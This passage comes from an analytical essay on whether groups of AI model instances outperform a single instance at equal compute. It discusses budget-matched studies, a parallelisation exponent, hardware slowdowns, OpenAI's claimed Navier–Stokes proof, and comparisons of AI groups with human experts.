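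On a single machine, this kind of variety takes much more memory than running extra copies of one model, which share a single set of weights. Two models the size of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash would take up 1,022 GB of the eight-chip server's 1,128 GB, leaving little room for caches, and a third wouldn't fit. The operator could load several smaller models instead, but each would probably be less capable.

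In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) take the idea of complementary members furthest. Their "patchwork AGI" hypothesis is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do any task people routinely do, could first emerge from a network of agents, none of which is generally intelligent alone. Agents would use existing shared communication standards to pass each task to whichever member had the right skill or tool. AGI could emerge suddenly if somebody introduced a much better system for assigning tasks to existing agents.

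They illustrate this with a financial report. One agent searches for news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third writes code to analyse the trends, and a lead agent combines the results. The group can produce a report that no single agent in it could. But these agents differ mainly in their tools. A single instance with all of those tools might write the same report, only more slowly.

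*From AGI to ASI* (2026) extends the argument to groups made entirely of copies, on the grounds that they should coordinate well because they can exchange so much information so quickly. This is plausible for dividing up work but less convincing for judgment, since Bertalanič and Fortuna's copies lost much of their variety by reading one another's answers.

Tomašev and colleagues propose testing for a patchwork AGI by checking whether the network routinely solves tasks, across many fields, that none of its members can solve alone. A fair version of this test for a group of copies would give a single copy all the group's tools and as much computation as the whole group used.

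## Whether a group beats one instance given the same computing budget

Few comparisons give a single instance the same tools and total budget as the group. A group of ten usually spends several times as many tokens as the single instance it is compared with, so a better result could come from cooperation or from the extra tokens. Suppose ten instances match the engineer by finding the double retry in the online shop's program. If one instance working ten times as long would also have found it, the tokens spent, rather than the number of instances, explain the result.

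There is good reason to suspect that a group's advantage comes from using more tokens. Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) note in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* that Anthropic attributes 80% of the variation in the performance of its group of research agents to token use alone.

### What has to be equal

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) lists six resources that a comparison on "the same budget" could hold equal: tokens spent on reasoning, total tokens, money, time, the number of separate attempts, and calls to outside tools and checkers. Matching one often leaves another unequal. On the DGX Station, sixteen instances write as much in an hour as one instance writes in about 4.6 hours, so a comparison that matches tokens gives the single instance about 4.6 times as long as the group.

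The computing budgets don't always have to be exactly equal. If a single instance does as well as the group with less computing, cooperation added nothing on that task. A win for the group shows that cooperation helped only if the single instance used at least as much computing. Likewise, a loss for the group is inconclusive if the group used less.

Debates cost more than they seem to, because every instance has to read its teammates' answers. If K instances debate for T rounds, and each reads the other K − 1 answers from the previous round, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates that the debate uses as many tokens as

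KT + (T − 1) × K(K − 1) × r

separate answers. Here r is the reply's share of the tokens in one prompt and reply. Five instances that debate for two rounds, with replies as long as the prompt, use as many tokens as 20 separate answers. A fair opponent for them is a vote among twenty instances.

Even a vote among five can reverse a result. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined 14 comparisons that Choi and colleagues published in 2025. On average, a single instance answered 67.0% of the questions correctly and five debating instances answered 71.5%, so debate seems to help. But a vote on the answers the five gave before the debate began scored 74.7%. The debate cost more and made the group worse. (Five instances that vote are also a group, so this is evidence against communication and not against using several instances.)

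Across the nine studies in the same audit, communicating groups scored an average of 4.2 percentage points below alternatives that voted or had a matched budget. The groups did worse in eight studies and better in one. Groups beat a single quick answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those they no longer won when the alternative could draw several answers.

### What messages leave out

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to expect one instance to win. They rely on the data processing inequality, the standard result in information theory that processing data cannot add information about anything outside the data.

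Let Y be the correct answer to a question, C everything in the context of an instance that works alone, and M the messages that a group's members send one another. The group produces M from C, so M cannot contain more information about the answer than C does:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

The symbol I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. An instance with the full context could write the same messages itself and apply any method for working out the answer from them, so it would be right just as often as someone who had only the messages. It could also do better by using a detail that the messages omit, such as a payment retry that one instance judged harmless and didn't report. The lowest achievable error rate with the full context is therefore never higher than with the messages alone.

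The argument holds only if the single instance uses its context perfectly. Real models overlook relevant passages, particularly when the context is long or full of distractions. If a model effectively works from a degraded version of C, the inequality no longer establishes which side has more information. A group whose members each read a short, clean extract could then do better.

It also requires that the lone instance has access to everything the group knows. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi extends the proof to instances that hold different evidence, where messages can help. Suppose three instances each see a different tossed coin, and the question is whether the number of heads is odd. Seeing one or two of the coins gives no clue to the answer, but seeing all three settles it. A single instance that saw all three coins would need no messages, so this matters mainly when the evidence is too much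 to fit in one context.

Most importantly, the inequality concerns information, not computation. A proof adds no information in this sense, because the theorem already follows from its axioms, but finding one can take years. A real model often improves when it thinks for longer about the same text, and instances can do some of that thinking by exchanging messages. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi concludes that only experiments can show whether this works better than the alternatives.

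### One instance against five kinds of group

Tran and Kiela ran such an experiment on questions that combine several facts, such as where the founder of a company went to school. They used Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. Every arrangement had the same cap on thinking tokens, which the members of a group had to divide among themselves.

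The table gives the average accuracy over the four models and two sets of questions, for the single instance and three of the five kinds of group.

| Cap on thinking tokens | One instance | Chain of instances, one step each | Debate between two | Separate answers, then a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
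| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

The single instance was three points ahead of the debate at 1,000 tokens, but less than one point ahead at 10,000. Some groups beat the single instance at 100 tokens, but that is too few for useful reasoning. The experiment is therefore good evidence that, on these questions, groups use a moderate budget less effectively than a single instance, while most arrangements perform about equally with a large one. Even at 10,000 tokens, the chain remained clearly behind, as did groups that split each question into subtasks and worked on them in parallel, which scored 39.9%.

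The lone instance often stopped well short of the limits. With a limit of 1,000, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about half as much visible reasoning alone as in the chain. This makes the result worse for the groups, since the lone instance did at least as well with less computing.

Still, the chain and the single instance failed on partly different questions. Out of 1,175 questions given to Gemini 2.5 Flash, only the chain failed on 124 and only the single instance failed on 72. The chain considered about twice as many named people, places and other things, which sometimes helped it find the answer but more often led it to a wrong one. A perfect checker choosing between the two would have raised accuracy from the single instance's 33% to 39%, but would have required running both.

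Tran and Kiela also tested whether groups do better when a model uses its context poorly. They replaced some of the context's words with random ones and gave Qwen3-30B 1,000 thinking tokens. The single instance was ahead when they replaced 30% of the text, and the chain was clearly ahead at 70%. This supports the theory, but real files aren't corrupted this way. They also tried adding irrelevant sentences on the same topic, which is much closer to what an agent finds in a real project, and the single instance kept a small lead throughout.

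Splitting information can reduce success far more in programming. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) compares one agent given two requirements for a program with two agents given one each. When the requirements contradicted each other, the single agent passed 98% of the time and the two parallel agents only 38%, although all of them could run the correct tests. When the second agent started from the first one's finished code instead, the pair recovered much of the difference and used 17% to 18% more tokens than the single agent. The parallel agents worked without communicating, so the gap measures the effect of separation, and good messages might reduce it.

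### How a lone instance wastes a large budget

One instance often can't turn a larger budget into better work, though all of this assumes it can. Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, gave 1,000 difficult multiple-choice questions to Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. A single answer with step-by-step reasoning was right 64.3% of the time. They then tried several ways of using up to twenty times as much computation, measured as estimated running time. When one instance used the extra computation to criticise and revise its own answer, it did worse than before.

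Using several instances helped. A vote among ten separate answers scored 68.7%, a debate between four instances scored 70.0%, and a mixture of agents scored highest, at 71.4%. In a mixture of agents, five instances answer separately, then five more read all the answers and write better ones. After another such round, a final instance combines the results.

Each score had a margin of error of about three points, roughly the size of the advantage over voting. The pattern is more convincing than one pair of scores because it recurred across many settings and on a second set of questions. But Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested another open-weight model on the same benchmark and found that debate scored 1.5 points below voting with equal tokens. On questions like these, communication probably adds or subtracts a point or two.

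The larger disagreement is about one instance working alone, and differences between the models probably explain much of it. Llama 3.1 was not trained to reason at length, so a single instance has no good way to use twenty times the budget. The models in Tran and Kiela's experiment were trained to reason at length. A single instance's ability to use the same budget can therefore differ greatly between experiments.

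Lyu and colleagues had OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, build whole programs from a description, using either a single instance of GPT-5.6 Sol or one that could start up to 20 subagents. In ProgramBench, one of their two sets of tasks, the agent could run a finished copy of the program it had to rebuild, but it never saw the tests that decided its score. On randomly chosen tasks, subagents raised the share of tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. At equal cost, the single instance did as well or better.

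The gap was wider on some hard tasks. In rebuilding a database tool called atlas, the single instance passed 47% of the tests and the group passed 77%. But the single instance had stopped with time left because its own checks passed. With a short instruction to explore the original program thoroughly before writing any code, it reached 75% for a fraction of the group's cost, so most of the group's apparent advantage came from more checking rather than teamwork. A newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, reached 88% alone without that instruction, and subagents added only 2 points.

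To remove the effect of early stopping, Lyu and colleagues made both the group and the single instance keep working on three hard tasks until a budget of up to 20 hours ran out. At equal cost, the group overtook the single instance late in these runs, unless the group's code broke. As its context filled up, the single instance kept making small edits to the same code with little improvement.

The researchers then gave that code to a series of new sessions, run one at a time and each starting with an empty context. Progress was faster at first on all three tasks. Part of the benefit of subagents therefore comes from starting with an empty context, which an operator can do without running anything in parallel.

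The rest of the group's lead may come from how it organised the code. The single instance did clearly worse than the group on a program it had put almost entirely in one file. When it had divided the code into modules, the two did about equally well or the single instance did better. Three tasks are too few to be sure, but these long group runs cost about $500 each on average, which explains why there aren't more.

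### When splitting the budget pays

Splitting a budget is most attractive when a scorer can rate every attempt, because a group can keep its best result and discard the others. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, describe this with a simple model. Suppose one run scores μ on average, with a standard deviation of σ, which measures how much the scores vary from run to run. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of n separate runs scores on average

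μ + σ × aₙ

The number aₙ grows slowly, from 0.56 for two runs to 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. If every run scores the same (σ is zero), extra runs gain nothing.

The same budget could instead pay for one run that is n times as long. If the longer run scores μ_long on average, splitting pays when

μ_long − μ < σ × aₙ

In one task, agents improve a program that sorts the members of a network into categories. Agents using the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B scored 52.0 on average after six hours and 52.7 after twelve. Scores varied by about 12 points, so the better of two separate six-hour runs should score almost 7 points above the average, while six more hours in a single run added 0.7.

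Wang, Chen and colleagues tested pairs of agents that shared notes while they worked. Two agents working for six hours raised the average by 5.4 points. Two separate attempts should give roughly the same gain, so cooperation between two agents probably contributed little. However, the researchers report that the pairs did better than separate six-hour agents.

Cooperation contributed more in groups of ten. The best of ten separate agents scored 69.1 on the same task, close to the 70 that the model predicts. Ten agents sharing notes scored 79.0 in the same amount of time. Sharing notes also beat picking the best of the separate agents on most of the twelve tasks, which ranged from faster code for AI chips to computer-checked mathematics.

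With a budget of 100 agents, ten groups of ten beat 100 separate agents on ten of the twelve tasks, and beat a single group of 100 by 8% to 30% on all four tasks where the researchers tried that arrangement. A single group of 100 has no other result to use if it settles on a poor approach. The members of each group shared notes on a forum, and results got worse when one member was given the job of assigning work. Cursor found the opposite when its agents built a database, perhaps because a database has many parts to assign, while these tasks mostly had one solution to improve.

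The budget could also go toward a better model. Wunderlich and colleagues found that a single 70B instance scored 64.3% on their multiple-choice questions, while no arrangement of Llama 3.1 8B reached 53%, even with more computation. The results were more even with a scorer. Wang, Chen and colleagues compared groups of the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model with five separate runs of GPT-5.6 Sol at the same price, and the groups won on four of eight tasks. On one of those tasks, turning a mathematical proof into a form that a computer could check, eight groups of ten scored 52.0 and the five GPT-5.6 Sol runs scored 47.9.

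The cost comparison favours the small model, because the researchers priced it by chip time and GPT-5.6 Sol by the token, and the token price presumably includes OpenAI's margin. Still, at a similar cost, eighty weaker instances sometimes did better than five strong ones.

The formula also shows when splitting fails. If the shop's fault takes five hours of diagnosis in which each step depends on the last, sixteen half-hour runs will probably all stop at the same early point. Their scores will be low and nearly identical, so choosing the best gains almost nothing. One eight-hour run is a much better use of the budget.

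### Which tasks suit a group

Kim and colleagues compared several arrangements of instances on very different tasks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The Decoder's *More AI agents isn't always better, new Google and MIT study finds* summarises the first version of their results. On a financial analysis that splits into sales, costs and market data, groups with a lead instance did 80.9% better than one instance. On planning in the game Minecraft, where making each object uses up materials and so affects what later steps can use, every kind of group did 39% to 70% worse.

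The Decoder reports that all the arrangements had the same token budget. According to Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, the researchers instead matched the maximum number of steps, and the efficiency figures suggest that token use differed. Single agents completed about three times as many tasks per token as groups with a lead, and almost five times as many as the hybrid groups. If the groups used more tokens, their losses on Minecraft are even stronger evidence against them, and their gain on financial analysis is weaker evidence in their favour.

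The result in a household simulation was similar to the one in Minecraft, but milder. In *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, 2026), a planner set goals, an executor acted on them, and a critic commented when the executor got stuck. All three roles ran the small model Qwen2.5-7B. Software searched for better prompts for the team and for a single agent, using the same number of model calls for each. Afterwards, the team completed 76.9% of 134 tasks and the single agent 75.4%, a difference that could easily be chance.

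The budget was equal only during the search. On the test, the team made 1.8 times as many calls per task as the single agent, but its result was not clearly better. On a shopping task it scored lower than the single agent, though that difference could also be due to chance. The search had also left the planner's and critic's prompts empty, which suggests that a model this small may gain little from being split into three roles.

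A group has less to add when one instance already does well. Kim and colleagues found that extra agents tended to bring only small gains or losses once a single agent's success rate passed about 45%. Lyu and colleagues' results with newer models fit that pattern, as do Wang, Chen and colleagues' results from repeating their comparison with the stronger DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. But a group doesn't always help when one instance does poorly. Qwen3-30B answered only about a quarter of Tran and Kiela's questions correctly, and dividing the work still didn't improve its results.

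Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, gained more from a group. *SwarmBench* let a single instance reason, reflect and revise until it had used the same budget as a group with a lead, and the group still did better on three of the four tasks. In Wunderlich and colleagues' experiment, revision was the least useful way to spend a budget, so a single instance with fresh sessions or several attempts might have come closer to the group.

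Groups can also do worse than a single agent on tasks with a reliable scorer. *SoL-Pi* (2026), a study of the software that runs agents, includes a two-hour search for the fastest version of a small program. A single agent got the program down to 1,333 machine cycles for $39. One group reached 1,127 cycles, but it spent about $60, so the result doesn't show that a group does better on the same budget. Another group, running on different software, spent $82, about twice as much as the single agent, and reached only 1,366.

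It's harder to say whether a group can ever do something that one instance could not do with unlimited time. Understanding AI describes a September 2026 paper from Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley in which groups scored higher than single agents that had plenty of time and resources, and completed one task that the single agent never finished. Groups helped most on long tasks where agents could check their progress. Understanding AI cautions that a few examples may not generalise.

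A single instance might eventually have reached the Navier–Stokes result too, since Noam Brown gives the use of many agents less than 10% of the credit. Nobody has reported trying it with a single instance.

The best use of a fixed budget therefore depends on the task.

| Kind of task | Best-supported use of a fixed budget | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Short questions with all the facts in one context | One instance, if the model can reason at length; otherwise separate answers and a vote, perhaps with instances that combine them | Several studies, but differences of only a few points |
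| Steps that each depend on the last | One instance | Large losses for groups in Minecraft, roughly a tie on household tasks |
| Separate pieces that need different information | A lead instance with subagents | A large gain on financial analysis, though token use was probably unequal |
| A whole program built from a description | One instance with instructions to test thoroughly; fresh sessions or subagents if it gets stuck | Good for ordinary runs, but only three tasks for very long ones |
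| A solution that a scorer can rate | Several small groups, keeping the best result | Twelve tasks, mostly with one 27-billion-parameter model |

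## What changes as the number of instances grows

The right number of instances also depends on when the work is due. In tests Anthropic ran with different numbers of instances, larger groups finished sooner but ended up scoring about the same as smaller ones.

### One instance against three and five

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, which describes the company's pre-release tests of the model, compares single instances with groups of three and five. One member of each group led the others and submitted the final answer, but all members had the same tools and saw the whole task. They could message each other, or stop and wait for a message.

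The groups of three worked on ProgramBench, a set of programs that agents rebuild from documentation and a finished copy. Anthropic used 166 of the 200 programs, leaving out those whose original version scored below 90% on the hidden tests. Each instance edited its own copy of the code and shared its changes through Git. Anthropic graded the work after every 100,000 tokens to track the score as it rose.

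Three instances reached a score of 0.6 about 1.8 times as fast as one. The group stayed ahead for most of the run, but the scores levelled off and converged near the end. A lead instance that could start subagents at any time, with up to four working at once, was also faster than one instance, though by less. The subagents received only the lead's instructions, so they lacked any details it left out.

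On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, groups of five instances answered 85.4% of the questions correctly, compared with 84.3% for one instance, and took a fifth of the time. The lone instance could use up to ten million tokens in sequence on a question, while each member of a group was limited to one million. Some of the difference in time may therefore come from these limits rather than from teamwork.

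The gain also depended on how hard the question was. Anthropic sorted the 1,266 questions by how often ten earlier versions of Claude had answered them correctly. On questions the earlier versions always got right, five instances were no faster than one, probably because coordinating took as much time as they saved. On questions the earlier versions got wrong more than half the time, five instances were typically about three times as fast as one. The hard questions take longest, so they account for most of the average time saved.

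A different arrangement scored highest, at 88.5%. Its lead had no search tools and could only start subagents and wait for them all to finish. But this lead had an unlimited token budget, so the extra four points could come from more searching. Anthropic found that groups generally reached the same score sooner by using more tokens.

### From ten to a hundred

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 in groups of up to 100 agents. Understanding AI reports that performance improved most between one agent and ten, and much less after that. The groups of 10 and 30 caught up with the group of 100 when they had more than two hours, so an operator who could wait until the next morning would have little reason to pay for another 70 or 90 agents.

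Even the first few extra agents can be poor value. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compares single agents with teams on a coding test, using Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT 6 Sol, each at medium and maximum reasoning settings. The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as the single agents, and only one of the four score differences, for GPT 6 Sol at the medium setting, was statistically significant. Vals AI suggests considering a higher reasoning setting before paying for a team.

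### What the parallelisation exponent measures

Economists usually find that a larger team finishes a job sooner but uses more hours of labour in total, because people duplicate work or get in one another's way. They use the rule that n workers do n^λ times the work of one, and call the exponent λ the "stepping on toes" parameter.

Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, estimated in 2026 that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for groups of GPT-5.6 Sol agents. In the post that Understanding AI quotes, he adds that this is similar to what economists find for human teams. In that range, ten instances would do the work of three to five.

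| Instances | Work done if λ is 0.5 | Work done if λ is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| 30 | 5.5 | 10.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 25 |
| 310 | 18 | 56 |

This table measures work in units of what one instance does and includes no comparison with a person. The tenth instance adds between 0.16 and 0.36 of a unit and the hundredth adds between 0.05 and 0.18, but an operator pays the full price for each.

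One way to estimate λ is to time a single instance and a group until they reach the same result. If the group is S times as fast,

λ = ln S / ln n

Three instances that are 1.8 times as fast as one give a λ of 0.54. Five that are three times as fast, as on the hard BrowseComp questions, give 0.68. Both values are within Ord's range, although they come from another company's model. On the easiest questions, five instances were no faster than one, so λ was zero. It therefore makes little sense to give a model's λ without naming the task.

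Timing both sides to the same result also avoids underestimating what extra instances contribute, which is easy to do when comparing scores. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, distinguishes two reasons why progress slows as researchers are added. They may duplicate work, or the remaining improvements may be harder. Suppose ten instances pass 80% of the tests for a program in the time that one passes 60%. The last tests are often the hardest, so the extra 20 points might take several times as much work, but a reader who compared only the scores could think the other nine instances had added little.

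Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, proposes an experiment to separate the two. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measure how far each group got in a fixed period. They could then see at what group size additional agents mostly repeat each other's work, and whether better coordination tools change that size. Anthropic's test of Opus 5.5 resembles the first half of this proposal.

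The exponent can explain why the smaller groups caught up. If a larger group follows the same path as a single instance, only faster, its score after t hours depends on n^λ × t. With λ at 0.6, the middle of Ord's range, a smaller group should then match 100 instances as follows.

| Instances | Hours needed to match 100 instances after two hours | Total instance-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 200 |
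| 30 | 4.1 | 124 |
| 10 | 8.0 | 80 |
| 1 | 32 | 32 |

Dividing the work among 100 instances saves 30 hours and uses more than six times as much labour. These figures are calculated rather than taken from Anthropic's data, but the pattern matches the one Anthropic found.

The assumption that scores converge fails if a larger group eventually reaches a score that a smaller one never would. This may have happened in the Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley paper, where only a team completed one of the tasks. Understanding AI also points out that λ could rise as companies get better at training agents to work together. But as long as the scores converge, an exponent of 0.5 or 0.7 describes how fast a group works and is not evidence that ten instances can solve a problem that one never would.

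### When the instances share one machine

These speed-ups assume that each instance in the group runs as fast as it would alone. Anthropic calculated the times by counting the tokens each instance read and wrote, converting them to time at fixed speeds, and adding the time the tools had taken. This keeps the comparison between arrangements fair because a busy server can't distort the result. The assumption may also be close to accurate in a large data centre.

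Instances that share a single machine slow each other down. On the DGX Station, sixteen instances each write at 29% of the speed of one instance running alone. To estimate how much faster the sixteen would finish a shared job than one instance would, we have to multiply n^λ, the speedup if every instance ran at full speed, by 0.29.

| Instances | Speed of each, compared with one alone | Group's speed if λ is 0.5 | If λ is 0.7 | If λ is 1 |
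|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69% | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 46% | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| 8 | 42% | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| 16 | 29% | 1.2 | 2.0 | 4.6 |

At the bottom of Ord's range, sixteen instances on this machine would finish a shared job only about 1.2 times as fast as one, and four would be slightly slower than one. At the top of the range, sixteen would be twice as fast. Anthropic's group of five, which took a fifth of the time on BrowseComp, would probably be a little over twice as fast on this machine if writing took up nearly all the time.

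The table understates the speed of agents that spend much of the day waiting. While one instance runs a ten-minute test suite, the chips are free for the others, so each can write at closer to full speed. A larger server should also lose less speed with sixteen instances, though it too will slow down with enough of them. The last column applies to sixteen unrelated faults in the online shop's program, which the instances can fix without interfering with one another. Running many instances on one machine makes much more sense when there are many separate jobs.

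### Ceilings and turning points

If λ is positive, the power law n^λ passes any number once there are enough instances, so the rule implies that a large enough group could finish any job in a second. Trammell thinks this is implausible. He imagines trying to double the productivity of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because somebody has to identify an improvement, install it and test it, and then do this several more times.

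He therefore adds a ceiling that depends on what he calls parallelisation technology, which is whatever lets people or agents divide the work, do it at the same time and combine the results. Useful research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or this technology. If current tools can keep only four instances busy on a fault, a fifth adds nothing until the tools improve. An accurate simulator would raise the ceiling for the robot factory, because engineers could test many changes at once. Carlini did something similar for his sixteen instances when he used GCC to turn one bug into many.

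More copies of a model than people should be able to work together, because a new instance can begin with the same weights and context as the others, and instances can share code and records without years of training. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time jump in how many researchers can collaborate. But the copies' similarity is also a drawback. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

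AI companies can already run far more instances than they have researchers, but the effect on their own research seems modest so far. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the company's internal measures don't show a sustained doubling in the pace of development because of AI. According to Understanding AI, Noam Brown of OpenAI doesn't expect groups of agents to make AI research a hundred times as fast any time soon, but he doesn't rule out three times. If λ were 0.6 and nothing else held the research back, tripling the pace would take about six times as many researchers of the same quality, and a hundredfold increase would take more than 2,000 times as many. Experiments also need chips and time, so the pace of research depends on more than the number of agents.

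Beyond some size, a group can get worse. Suppose every instance spends 2% of its time reading messages from each of its teammates. The useful work of n instances is then

n × (1 − 0.02(n − 1))

Ten instances do the work of about eight. Total output peaks at 25 or 26 instances, which do the work of 13. Forty do the work of fewer than nine, and fifty do the work of one, because each spends 98% of its time reading. A lead or a shared set of notes avoids this decline by reducing how much each instance has to read, which is one reason Cursor's workers don't talk to one another.

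In the flag-guessing game described earlier, the main problem for the larger groups was that they split into camps, not that they lost time. More time to talk might have made the camps more confident. The best group size was sixteen, but that probably depends on the game. If each agent had seen more of the flag, fewer agents would have been enough.

Coordination can also break down as soon as a second instance is added, as it did when two agents each received one of two contradictory requirements for a program. Tests of group size need to include a single instance, because a curve that rises smoothly from ten instances to a hundred would not show a loss that occurs in going from one instance to two.

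### Agreement is not correctness

For some decisions, a group only needs to agree. If sixteen instances are writing one program, it hardly matters whether they express prices in cents or dollars, as long as they all use the same unit. A group that settles such questions quickly is well coordinated, and it makes sense to ask how large a group can get before it stops reaching agreement.

When several instances look for the cause of a fault, they can all agree and still be wrong. Suppose a shop is charging customers twice, there are two equally likely explanations, and each instance picks the right one 60% of the time. If ten instances investigate independently and all choose the same explanation, it has about a 98% chance of being right. If one instance investigates and the other nine adopt its answer, the chance is 60%, though the shop's owner still sees ten matching reports.

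Real groups fall between these extremes, and discussion moves them towards the second, as it did with Bertalanič and Fortuna's debating copies. The owner would learn more by asking one instance to reproduce the double charge than by asking twenty more for their opinion. If the double charge still happens after the repair, the diagnosis was wrong or incomplete, however many instances supported it.

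### Ten thousand agents and one proof

The largest group with a famous result worked on the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI claims in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that its agents proved that the motion of a fluid can break down. In their solution, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth force acts on it. The speed of a shrinking vortex then grows without limit in a finite time, although its energy stays finite.

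This claim has much better support than the agents' agreement alone. After the 88-hour run, GPT-6 Astra spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and verifying it, and OpenAI published both versions. Lean can check the steps, but people still have to confirm that the definitions and final statement match the official problem. In September 2026, Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* still described it as a possible solution.

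About 10,000 agents were working at once in the group that found the proof. OpenAI estimates that agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on the problem, which is 13 million per agent if divided among 10,000. They also sent about 2.7 million messages, or 270 per agent, roughly one every 20 minutes. No agent can have read more than a small share of these messages, because even at an average of 50 tokens each, they would fill more than a hundred contexts of a million tokens. So the agents probably worked more like a large scientific field, where people know a little of what others are doing, than like a small team.

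Nobody knows how many of the agents were necessary. Brown said on a podcast that he had no evidence that the problem needed 10,000, and that 1,000 might have done nearly as well. Understanding AI reports that he said OpenAI hadn't run the comparison because it is so expensive. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) puts the original cost in the "millions of dollars". Running a tenth as many agents for the same time might cost hundreds of thousands, but a single run would be weak evidence because it could succeed or fail by luck.

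OpenAI also changed too much during the original run for it to show the effect of the number of agents. It started with separate groups on several famous problems and asked some to prove a version of the Navier–Stokes statement and others to disprove it. When one group solved a related problem, OpenAI moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. It switched the agents to a further trained version of the model as soon as one was available. It also used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. Any of these changes could have mattered more than adding the last 9,000 agents.

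Ord's range for λ, 0.5 to 0.7, gives a very rough estimate of how much the number of agents sped up the work. In that range, 10,000 agents do the work of 100 to 630, so one agent would need between one and six years to do what the group did in 88 hours. With λ at 0.6, a thousand agents would need about two weeks. These figures apply the rule to groups far larger than any for which anyone has checked it, and they assume that a single agent could keep making progress for years.

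Brown said he wouldn't give the use of many agents even 10% of the credit. Multi-agent reasoning is his own field, so he has no obvious motive to play it down. But credit is hard to divide when a result depends on both the model and the number of agents. A weaker model might never have found the proof with any number of agents, and one instance of the strong model might not have found it until 2029. If so, the proof was possible because of the model, but it came in September 2026 rather than years later because many instances worked on it.

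The related problem is more interesting for a single machine. This problem is whether the same kind of breakdown can happen in a fluid described by the Euler equations, with no viscosity and no outside force. OpenAI had included it among the "easier" problems and says that nearly 100 agents solved it in about 50 hours. An eight-chip server has room for that many instances of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each with a context of 128,000 tokens.

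Speed would be a greater obstacle than memory. If these agents wrote at the same average rate as the Navier–Stokes group, about 41 tokens per second each, they produced about 740 million tokens. The DGX Station, running sixteen instances of DeepSeek's model, would need about three weeks to write that many, compared with ten years for the Navier–Stokes run. Three weeks is probably an underestimate, because OpenAI's unreleased model is probably much larger and slower to run. OpenAI hasn't reported whether ten agents, or one, could also have solved the Euler problem.

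## Direct comparisons of AI groups with human experts

Nearly all the tests described so far compare AI groups with other AI groups or with a single instance. A few compare them with people, mostly in machine-learning research, medicine and forecasting. The AI groups often won, but they also tended to have more attempts, more feedback or better tools than the people they beat.

### The best of several attempts

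In 2024, METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, gave experts and agents the same machine-learning problems under several time limits. The agents did better than the experts with two hours but worse with eight. The test, RE-Bench, has seven open-ended problems, such as making code for an AI chip run faster. Each starts from working code, and the score depends on how far the person or agent improves it.

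METR also scored both the agents and the human experts by their best result from k separate attempts. For the agents, this is equivalent to running k instances that never communicate and letting a reliable scorer choose between them. RE-Bench therefore came close to measuring how many instances match an expert, but the best of four human attempts is the best of four experts, whereas an employer with one expert gets one attempt. METR also added up the hours, so four two-hour attempts counted as eight hours, although four instances running side by side would finish in two. Comparing the best of k instances with one expert's single attempt, under the same deadline, would favour the group more than METR's design did.

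Newer models score much higher on RE-Bench. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* explains that a score of 0 means no improvement on the starting code and 1 means matching a baseline set by human experts. The best AI score rose from 0.61 at the end of 2024 to 1.13 a year later. The later score, from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, covers only five of the seven problems and is measured against a human baseline from 2024. Nobody seems to have repeated the whole contest with new experts and several time limits.

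Although the model passed the baseline, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) puts its overall RE-Bench score "substantially below" the level at which the company would start to worry about automated AI research. Epoch AI gives a good reason for caution, which is that the benchmark's problems are clean and provide quick feedback, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many tasks at once.

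### Why a second run adds less than the first

METR (2026) has since proposed using money instead of hours to measure the point where people overtake agents. An agent's "expenditure horizon" on a problem is the budget at which the agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The person would achieve more than the agent only with a larger budget.

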